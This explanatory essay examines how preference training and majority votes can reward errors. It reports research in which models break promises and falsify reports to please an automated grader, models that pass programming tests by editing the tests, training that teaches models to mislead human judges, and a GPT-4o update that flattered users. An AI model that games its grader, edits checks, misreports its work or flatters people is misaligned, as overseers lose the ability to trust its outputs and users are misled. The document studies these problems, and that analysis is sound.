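A split vote usually contains mistakes. Suppose a reporter must judge which of two responses about summer is better. The translator picks the plain one and matches 30 per cent of the votes, while the simulator picks the polished one and matches 70 per cent. Training on these votes rewards a correct second-degree estimate, of what voters prefer, over a true answer, even if the network has the information to give either.

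This argument is about what training could produce, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter it would produce. A reporter that copies labels also differs slightly from a policy that earns a reward, because simulating the raters would help the policy only where the reward model predicts them accurately. Elsewhere, the policy would earn more reward by simulating the reward model, including its errors.

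### An experiment on what models do for their graders

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models act on what they believe the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its users intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users intend. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models conflicting information about what the grader rewards and what users intend.

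They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one set, the grader preferred one code style and users preferred another; in a second set, these preferences were reversed. The styles differed only in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was the correct choice. They trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy writes code in the style the grader preferred in its training documents, the model is sensitive to what the grader rewards.

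The researchers used this indirect method for two reasons. A model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise the situation as a test and choose what it thinks the testers want. Documents about the grader alone would also be ambiguous, because a model might infer that users share the grader's preference. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style because the documents said EU law favoured it, reasoning that the leadership must endorse EU law.

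They first tested the method on three models, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The results mostly matched the party each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did so.

They then examined four stages of a single training run of a version of OpenAI's o3 that was trained for capabilities, without safety training. During the run, the model increasingly wrote code that followed the grader's supposed preferences over EU law or the preferences of users or the leadership. Little changed in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

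Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
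|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one late example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, then wrote about how the grader would score the task. It made the promise and broke it. The pattern also appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

This is good evidence of second-degree play. The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its judge, and in the example it disregarded another party's wishes even though it could state them correctly. There is no third-degree play here, because the grader doesn't try to predict other graders.

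Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the effect in two models supplied by Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the tests. On short tasks, the model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

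Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. The main limit here is that o3's grader was a program that checks code, not a reward model fitted to raters' votes. A model may also attend to its grader in programming tasks without doing so in conversation. The closest evidence is a 2025 experiment cited in the paper, in which Marks and colleagues taught a model what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model began to behave accordingly.

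In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the main result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after comparable training, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to get the documents to work. The failed replication is therefore weaker evidence against the main result, but the same difficulty makes the method harder to prove wrong.

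Meinke, one of the researchers behind the o3 experiment, writes that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. One training run and a failed repetition aren't enough to establish that claim, but evidence from Anthropic's models, which Højmark and colleagues also discuss, gives it some support. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they suppressed its influence, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

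### Why varied training may favour anticipation

If habits and anticipation both earn reward, which of them spreads depends on the pressures in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for studying these pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the pressures that cause it, so researchers can measure what they have so far mostly argued about in words. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

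Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training equally among a hundred kinds of task, and each kind has its own habit that earns a high reward. Each habit is reinforced by only a hundredth of the training. But working out what the grader rewards can earn a high reward on every kind of task, so all of the training can reinforce it. *Physics of RL*, an essay that explores this with a toy model, finds that with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety this takes.

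Anticipating what raters think seems to give a policy an advantage in preference training, because one reward model scores responses to prompts ranging from recipes to legal questions. The advantage is smaller than in the example with a hundred separate habits, because a habit such as polish also raises the reward on nearly every prompt, and a policy can acquire it without estimating what raters think. Anticipation would raise the reward more than polish mainly where raters' tastes vary with the prompt, for instance if they reward warmth in medical advice and brevity in answers about software.

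The framework describes how a trait's frequency changes, so it can't establish on its own that a policy trained on human votes estimates what raters will choose. Testing that would require repeating the contrastive experiment with raters in place of the automated grader. If agreement payments had already pushed the raters to the third degree, a policy that passed the test would still be only at the second, because it would need to predict their votes but wouldn't have to work out their guesses about one another.

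## When AI judges and leaderboards feed the crowd's verdict back

The traders in Keynes's market set the price they are trying to predict. A reward model fitted once to finished votes can't change those votes. But a prediction of people's preferences can affect later results if developers use it to label new data, show it to raters before they vote, or use it to choose which model to release.

### AI judges as voters

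An AI judge is a language model that compares two responses in place of a human rater. Judges are cheap and quick, and *Judging with Confidence* used one for its preference labels. A developer can give a judge written criteria or tune it until its verdicts match those of human raters. A judge told to check facts might well reject the claim that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes summer, but tuning it to match votes would train it to choose the polished response despite that error.

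When a tuned judge labels new pairs, it predicts what most raters would choose, and the next reward model learns to predict the judge's choices. Calderon and colleagues proved that a judge selected for accuracy does best by always returning the majority's choice. Such a judge would pick the polished response in every pair like the one about summer. If half the labels came from the judge and half from individual people, the polished response would get 85 per cent of them, and the best-fitting reward gap would rise from 0.85 to 1.73.

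Developers may repeat the process, training each new judge on the previous judge's labels. The figures below assume that each judge learns those labels perfectly. The judge that favours polish adds 0.2 to the reward gap in every round.

| How the judge labels the pair | Polished share after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the share it learned | 70% | 70% | 70% |
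| Always picks the more popular response | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leans slightly towards polish | 74% | 86% | 95% |
| Leans slightly, but people supply a fifth of the labels | 73% | 79% | 81% |

Repetition is therefore harmless if judges preserve the vote share, but if they don't, even a slight lean builds up. Fresh human votes limit the drift, but they only bring the share back towards 70 per cent, which still favours the wrong answer.

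In this process, each new judge has to estimate the previous judge's estimate of average opinion. Developers who test the new judge on the old one's labels would count the old judge's mistakes as correct answers. But each judge learns from labels that are already fixed, whereas Keynes's traders guess at one another's current guesses. Judges would be in the traders' position if developers rewarded each one for agreeing with the rest of a panel, because each judge's vote would help set the verdict the others had to match.

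### What agreement with the majority shows

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares language models with people on tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes. For each study, 13 models and the three researchers classified the same 100 texts under the same written rules. The models agreed more with the researchers' majority label than with each researcher separately. The average gain was 0.08 in Krippendorff's α, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

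Agreement rose by almost as much, 0.07, when the researchers compared the models' majority verdict with individual people, so the first rise need not mean that the models are predicting average opinion. Taking a majority cancels some of the variation between individuals, whether they are people or models. Suppose three people and a model each choose a text's usual reading 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The model then agrees with any one person 68 per cent of the time and with their majority label 74 per cent of the time, even though it isn't predicting anyone's answer.

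Nakamura and colleagues warn that greater agreement need not mean more accurate labels, because a majority can override a defensible minority reading. They also found that the models disagreed mostly on texts that divided people. They measured the models' disagreement with Gini impurity, which is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed most, impurity averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 on the others. A panel of AI judges might therefore preserve some of the information in a split vote if developers kept every verdict. This remains to be tested on preference pairs, which come with much looser instructions than these political texts did.

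*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used the majority vote of three models to decide whether each of nearly 100,000 social media posts about the 2024 US election fell into categories such as conspiracy and satire. People labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts for comparison. The best combinations of models reached an average agreement (α) of 0.70, against 0.62 for the best sets of human labels. This doesn't show that the models' labels were more often right, because models that shared a misconception would also agree closely.

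Neither study tracks labels over successive rounds of training. Munir and colleagues warn of a closed loop in which models learn from data validated by their earlier versions, shutting out dissenting human views. Their review gives reasons to take the risk seriously, but it does not measure whether models drift away from correct answers.

### Suggestions that raters see first

Sometimes a person has the final say but sees an AI suggestion before deciding. Munir and colleagues describe a shift in data work from producing labels to checking a machine's labels. They conclude that workers who check labels are significantly more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of rejecting it. They cite six papers for this tendency, known as anchoring, but give no figure for its size. They also say that once a dataset reaches millions of items, people can only make spot checks.

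Suppose a judge recommends the polished response about summer, and half of the raters who would have rejected it switch to it. The vote moves from 70/30 to 85/15. If the judge had instead recommended the plain response, which is correct, and half of the other raters had switched, its share would have risen from 30 to 65 per cent. Anchoring adds votes to whichever response the judge recommends, so the harm depends on how often the judge is wrong.

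Here the judge's prediction of the raters' votes changes those votes, much as traders' expectations change a price. A rater who adopts the judge's suggestion is probably saving effort, and may not care what colleagues think. Paying raters for agreement would add a second motive. All the raters see the suggestion, so they could use it to predict each other's votes, like the public signal in Morris and Shin's model. Raters who follow it only because they expect their colleagues to do the same are reasoning at Keynes's third degree.

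Since March 2026, Arena, a public website where people compare AI models, has turned a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Models had an advantage in these comparisons if they came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena treats this as a bias and corrects for it statistically. Users may have come to prefer a familiar style, but a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began. This is only indirect evidence of anchoring, because users had seen earlier responses and not a suggested verdict.

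### Choosing the model that voters will like

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit to the votes then gives each model a score. According to Arena, the site had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes by mid-2026. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A model that beat a rival by 70 votes to 30 would be about 147 points ahead.

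The voters have no reason to guess how others will vote. They don't know which models they are comparing, and nobody rewards them for siding with the majority. An investor who backs the top-ranked developer because they expect other investors to do the same is playing Keynes's game, but that decision doesn't affect the anonymous votes.

Developers, however, gain by predicting how people will vote. They are like a photographer who shows several portraits to a few readers before choosing which one to send to Keynes's newspaper.

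*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had been doing this on a large scale. In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the site. A developer could see every variant's score and publish only the best.

Some of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much random error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

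Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was within statistical noise and that any developer may test variants. By its own analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes give an advantage of about 11 points, which fades to zero as new votes arrive. It also criticised a simulation in the paper that had produced much larger gains, because the size of those gains depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen.

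Both sides had a commercial interest. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but fresh votes don't correct voters' mistakes. Suppose one variant tends to write the polished response about summer and another the plain one. The first would do better in private testing and keep its lead after a million fresh votes. Arena, then called LMArena, considered it "a positive thing" when testing helps developers fit models to millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable for the tone of a letter, where the voter is the best judge, but much less so for an explanation with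 an error most voters miss.

### Llama 4 and training on Arena's data

Meta entered an experimental version of Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models, in Arena's leaderboard. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also added the publicly available version, and Maverick fell from second place to 32nd, according to the blog of the software company remio. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the published results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

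This is good evidence that a developer can gain many places by tailoring a model to voters' preferences. The rankings alone can't show whether the customised version was also less accurate.

Singh and colleagues compared approval with knowledge more directly. They trained three copies of a small language model on the same amount of data, varying only how much of it came from Arena. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers to 500 prompts from Arena users against answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

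| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena's data more than doubled the win rate with the judge but did not add knowledge of the kind that MMLU tests. The fall in MMLU scores is too small and uneven to count as drift away from correctness.

Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided these wins. The judge is an indirect but reasonable stand-in, since rankings based on this set of prompts correlate at 98.6 per cent with those based on Arena's human votes. Familiar questions may also have contributed to the wins, since 7.3 per cent of the Arena prompts that the researchers collected in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

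### Correcting for style

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the ranking, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the length of each response, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items, to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of winning = difference in model scores + weighted differences in style.

Fitting the scores and style weights together estimates how the models would compare if their responses had the same style. When LMSYS applied this correction to difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

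For the pair about summer, style control could in principle recover what the minority knew. Suppose the seven raters chose the polished response only for its looks. If both responses looked alike, those seven would choose at random and the three who caught the error would still choose the plain response, giving it 65 per cent of the votes on average. The gap would change from 0.85 in favour of the polished response to 0.62 in favour of the plain one.

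The style weights come from comparisons of every kind, so the correction is right for this pair only if style influenced voters as much here as it usually does. The correction also can't help if voters chose the polished response because they believed its explanation. If a longer answer is better because it contains more, the correction may remove credit it deserves.

Arena later developed a similar control for sentiment, after noticing that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. Each control removes the benefit of one known way to please voters, but developers who keep testing variants may find others.

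### How the rankings work in late 2026

The leading models' scores are now so close that a little extra appeal can move a model up many places. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1,526 points, and the model in 28th place had 1,482, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report in Chinese. A model with a 44-point lead would be expected to win only about 56 per cent of comparisons with the lower-ranked model.

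The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several private variants. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a variant before it shares the result privately with the developer. If the developer releases the model, its score remains preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these tests to help improve their models. Past voters can therefore influence the next model, but people still decide whether they like it.

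Arena no longer relies on votes alone. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to ask it to try again. Arena's *Product Changelog* also lists a factual accuracy ranking, added in July 2026 alongside the preference ranking. A model that often wrote the polished explanation of summer could rank high on preference but low on accuracy, which would give a developer who looked at both a reason to investigate.

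Later that month, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which replace new votes with predictions, ranking models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. If a developer trained a policy against a reward model fitted to similar data, the two reward models would probably share some mistakes. The policy could then rise in the automatic ranking by exploiting those mistakes, even if people disliked its responses. Arena's ordinary rankings provide a check on this, because models there must still win people's votes. But most voters might still choose the false explanation of summer.

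## How often the majority's choice is the correct one

Voters who prefer the false explanation of summer have made a mistake only if their job was to find the true one. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles that raters may have. They may extend the designers' judgement, deciding cases as the designers would if they had the time. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to make decisions that bind the developer, because they represent the public.

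| What raters provide | Which response is best | What a 70/30 vote means |
|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgement | The one the designers would choose | Some raters have misjudged what the designers want |
| Evidence about a fact | The correct one | Some raters are wrong about the fact |
| Evidence about public opinion | There may be no single best response | Opinion is divided, roughly 70 to 30 |
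| Authority to decide | The one that a fair procedure selects | The majority has outvoted the minority |

According to Coyne, majority labels usually suit designers' judgements and matters of fact, because disagreement there can count as error. They are unsuitable for measuring public opinion because they hide how divided it is. Where raters have authority, majority rule is a common starting point but needs a moral justification.

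Following the majority is not an error on a matter of taste. If two responses both correctly explained what causes summer, and 70 per cent of raters preferred the one with the warmer tone, a developer who trained a model to write warmly would disappoint a minority without misleading anyone. The majority's choice can differ from the best answer only where there is a standard other than the votes.

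The vote on the polished and plain responses mixes taste with fact, because raters may be rewarding the layout, the explanation or both. Typical instructions don't make clear which they should reward. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater could not tell from this whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words.

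Appealing to the raters' authority would not make the polished response correct either. On Coyne's account, raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to defer to them. Hired workers and visitors to a ranking website rarely meet those conditions. Even a representative assembly could decide only how a chatbot should talk about the seasons, because its decision would not change what causes them.

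### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority on questions of fact comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters make their mistakes independently. *Jury theorems*, a survey of such results, distinguishes two conclusions: larger groups are right more often than smaller ones, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

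If five independent raters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. If each is right only 30 per cent of the time, the chance of a correct majority is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163.

The majority of five raters is then right less often than one rater chosen at random, and the majority of 25 is right less than 2 per cent of the time. Under the theorem, adding raters strengthens whichever tendency the individuals have, whether towards the right answer or the wrong one.

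Independence is hard to satisfy. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that it requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, however, every juror sees the same evidence. A guilty defendant who seems innocent misleads all of them at once, and a bigger jury brings no new evidence. Raters who compare two responses are in much the same position, since they all read the same polished text and many learned the same myth about the Sun.

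Suppose that four pairs in five are ordinary, and each rater judges 80 per cent of them correctly. The remaining fifth contain an attractive error, and each rater judges only 30 per cent of those correctly. Raters are still right 70 per cent of the time on average, but pooling their votes helps much less than it would if they were equally accurate on every pair.

| Number of raters | Majority correct if each rater is right 70% of the time on every pair | Majority correct if each is right 30% of the time on every pair | Majority correct if ordinary and deceptive pairs are mixed |
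|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 80.3% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 80% |

In the mixed case, the majority of a large group is right about nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong about nearly all the deceptive ones, so hiring more people can't raise the majority's accuracy much above 80 per cent.

Raters' average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often their majority is right. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human annotators' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for groups of AI annotators. If the experts were always right, 70 per cent would fit both the most favourable column of the table and the mixed one. Some of the disagreement may also be about taste, on which the experts have no special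 authority.

The theorem's guarantee weakens further when voters copy a common source. Suppose each rater would be right 70 per cent of the time alone, but sees an AI judge's suggestion and adopts it with probability c. When the judge is wrong, each rater is right with probability 0.7(1 − c), which falls below half once c exceeds two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. Above that level, the majority in a large group will repeat nearly all of the judge's mistakes. Paying raters for agreement can have a similar effect.

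### Crowds and common misconceptions

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested crowds on questions with known answers. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a test of truthfulness and a podcast on bad health advice, and the rest from GPT-4. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing response as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

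Five crowd-workers without internet access voted on each pair. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This is a fairly good result, given how much effort had gone into the false responses. It also resembles the mixed case above, in which raters do well on most pairs and poorly on a deceptive minority. The researchers called the dataset a proof of concept. They measured difficulty by having Claude 2, an AI model from Anthropic, estimate how likely each misconception was to be true, and a claim that is hard for Claude 2 may not be equally hard for people.

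When a truthful response corrected the user without giving details, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response higher 95 per cent of the time. When the truthful response included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but it still lost 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. A short correct answer may therefore score lower because it lacks an explanation, as well as because it lacks polish, and a developer could fix the first problem without better-informed raters.

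Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of this preference in 15,000 votes from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict the votes. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of winning a vote. Truthfulness also helped, which conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is wrong. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

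### Confidence and length as signs of truth

Crowd workers judge well when they can see a fault just by reading. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97 per cent of the time. They also agreed closely on whether a response refused to answer, with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.64 for whether a response contained a factual error, which takes more work to check.

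To find out how much errors mattered to overall quality, the researchers had one group of workers mark errors and another rate the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

The three researchers then told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the workers. For comparison, they carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in authoritative responses. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

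Hosking and colleagues put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own labels, and acknowledged that the labels were not strictly unbiased. The result still matters for the jury theorem, because every reader of a response sees the same confident tone. If that tone makes each of them a little more trusting, they will err in the same direction.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is a more recent and larger analysis of ordinary ratings. It covers 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to responses from 21 language models in late 2023. Each person first said how much seven qualities mattered, including factual content, safety and creativity. Up to four models then answered the same prompt, and the person rated each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of every response. Seven were text proxies, simple measurements meant to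 stand in for the seven qualities, and the other five were not mentioned in the survey.

| Feature | Change in rating per standard deviation of the feature |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 points |
| Relevance to the prompt (text proxy) | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (text proxy) | +1.58 |
| Words of caution (text proxy) | +0.05 |

The five unmentioned features were at least as strongly tied to the ratings as the seven text proxies. The model that wrote a response and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the proxies raised this to 22.6 per cent, and adding the unmentioned features instead raised it to 23.1 per cent.

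People had rated the importance of factual, informative responses at 89 out of 100 on average, and they tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative. But the researchers had no independent check of accuracy. They estimated factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, which a false answer can also contain many of, so these data can't show whether the longer responses were more accurate.

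Some of the preference for length is plainly a matter of taste, since people who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. When people compared two responses from the same model later in a conversation, the association with length fell to 1.84 points, so some of the larger figure may reflect differences between models or between stages of a conversation. People who like detail are not wrong to vote for longer answers, but they are wrong to treat length as evidence that an answer's claims are true, for example that the Earth is nearer to the Sun in summer.

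### Votes that raters might not repeat

A vote can also be wrong because the rater had no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person judged the same or very similar material more than once. One person rated an AI's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a similar request worded differently. In the dataset that Chen and colleagues used, 20 per cent of such repeated judgements differed by at least 15 points, as did 36 per cent in a second dataset, on harmful prompts.

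On the harmful prompts, these swings did not look random, so they may not cancel out in a big group the way random swings largely would. The less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones, which helps explain why removing the least consistent people changed so many majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues had no answer key for harm, so they could show that the verdict depends on who votes, but not whether the consistent raters were right. They also leave open whether removing the others would produce a better reward model.

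Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would object if a choice they had just made was swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. On four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They raised no objection to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One person had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to Venus as the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the same person praised its "specific and accurate information".

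The 91 per cent is not an error rate, because people had already voted when the swap occurred and their votes did not change. Some may have noticed and not bothered to object. The reasons they wrote fitted the response they had chosen in about a third of the swaps and the substitute in about a fifth. Most of the rest were too vague to match with either. The page also showed only one response, whereas many rating websites keep both in view.

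Wu found that the choices themselves matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, a more direct sign of weak votes. But two people voting honestly would agree about as often, 58 per cent of the time, if opinion on every pair were split 70/30. Individuals can often disagree even when there is a clear majority, and low agreement between them can't be used to determine whether the majority is right.

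Wu also tested how unreliable votes affect a reward model, training two sizes of model on a large preference dataset after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of pairs. For the smaller model, the average reward gap halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong, and for the larger, when about 33 per cent were. Accuracy was a poor indicator of this effect, as the smaller model's fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped and by 4.5 with 30 per cent swapped.

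The pair about summer shows why. If 30 per cent of votes flip at random, the expected split moves from 70/30 to 58/42, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The best-fitting gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32, but the same response still wins. Random flips can't reverse the expected winner unless more than half of the votes flip. But a misconception shared by 70 per cent of raters does reverse it, and the resulting votes look perfectly consistent.

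When half of the labels were wrong, the votes carried no information. Wu used reward models trained on these labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more responses to choose from. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that a policy is improving, even in the limited sense of pleasing more raters.

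### When training makes errors more convincing

None of these raters judged responses from a model trained to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's verdicts on models' output before and after such training. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model based on general votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model earned its reward when its program passed two simple tests.

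The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students whether particular outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, and the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Correct verdicts, before and after training |
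|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

After training with the specialised reward model, readers went from being right slightly more than half the time to being wrong more than half the time. If their errors were independent and every question equally hard, a majority of five would have been right 63 per cent of the time before training and 34 per cent afterwards. Taking a majority vote among the same readers would have gone from helping modestly to hurting because the responses they judged had changed.

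Wen and colleagues paid these readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so the readers were not trying to match one another. A lack of time probably hindered them more than a lack of ability, because the answers counted as correct came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

Other researchers later examined the training code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500, so in most cases the language model could not have known the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The researchers repeated the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat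 the part with human readers or retest the other two set-ups.

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a rater with no time to read it. This justifies withholding the passage from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the language model, which then has no honest way to earn more reward and can improve only its rhetoric. The experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but better evidence about people, who still approved most of the wrong answers from the trained question-answering models despite having the passage and a financial reason to be right.

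### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

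The company added users' approval to its existing reward. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The two signals thus scored flattery differently, and the balance between them mattered more than either signal alone.

OpenAI had conflicting evidence before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", although nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new model's users reacted favourably, which persuaded the company to release it.

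That comparison was very unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoyed, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. In the terms of the jury theorem, the users in the trial and the users whose feedback was used for the reward shared a source of error, so asking more of them would not have helped. The few testers who objected were more informative than the much larger group of users.

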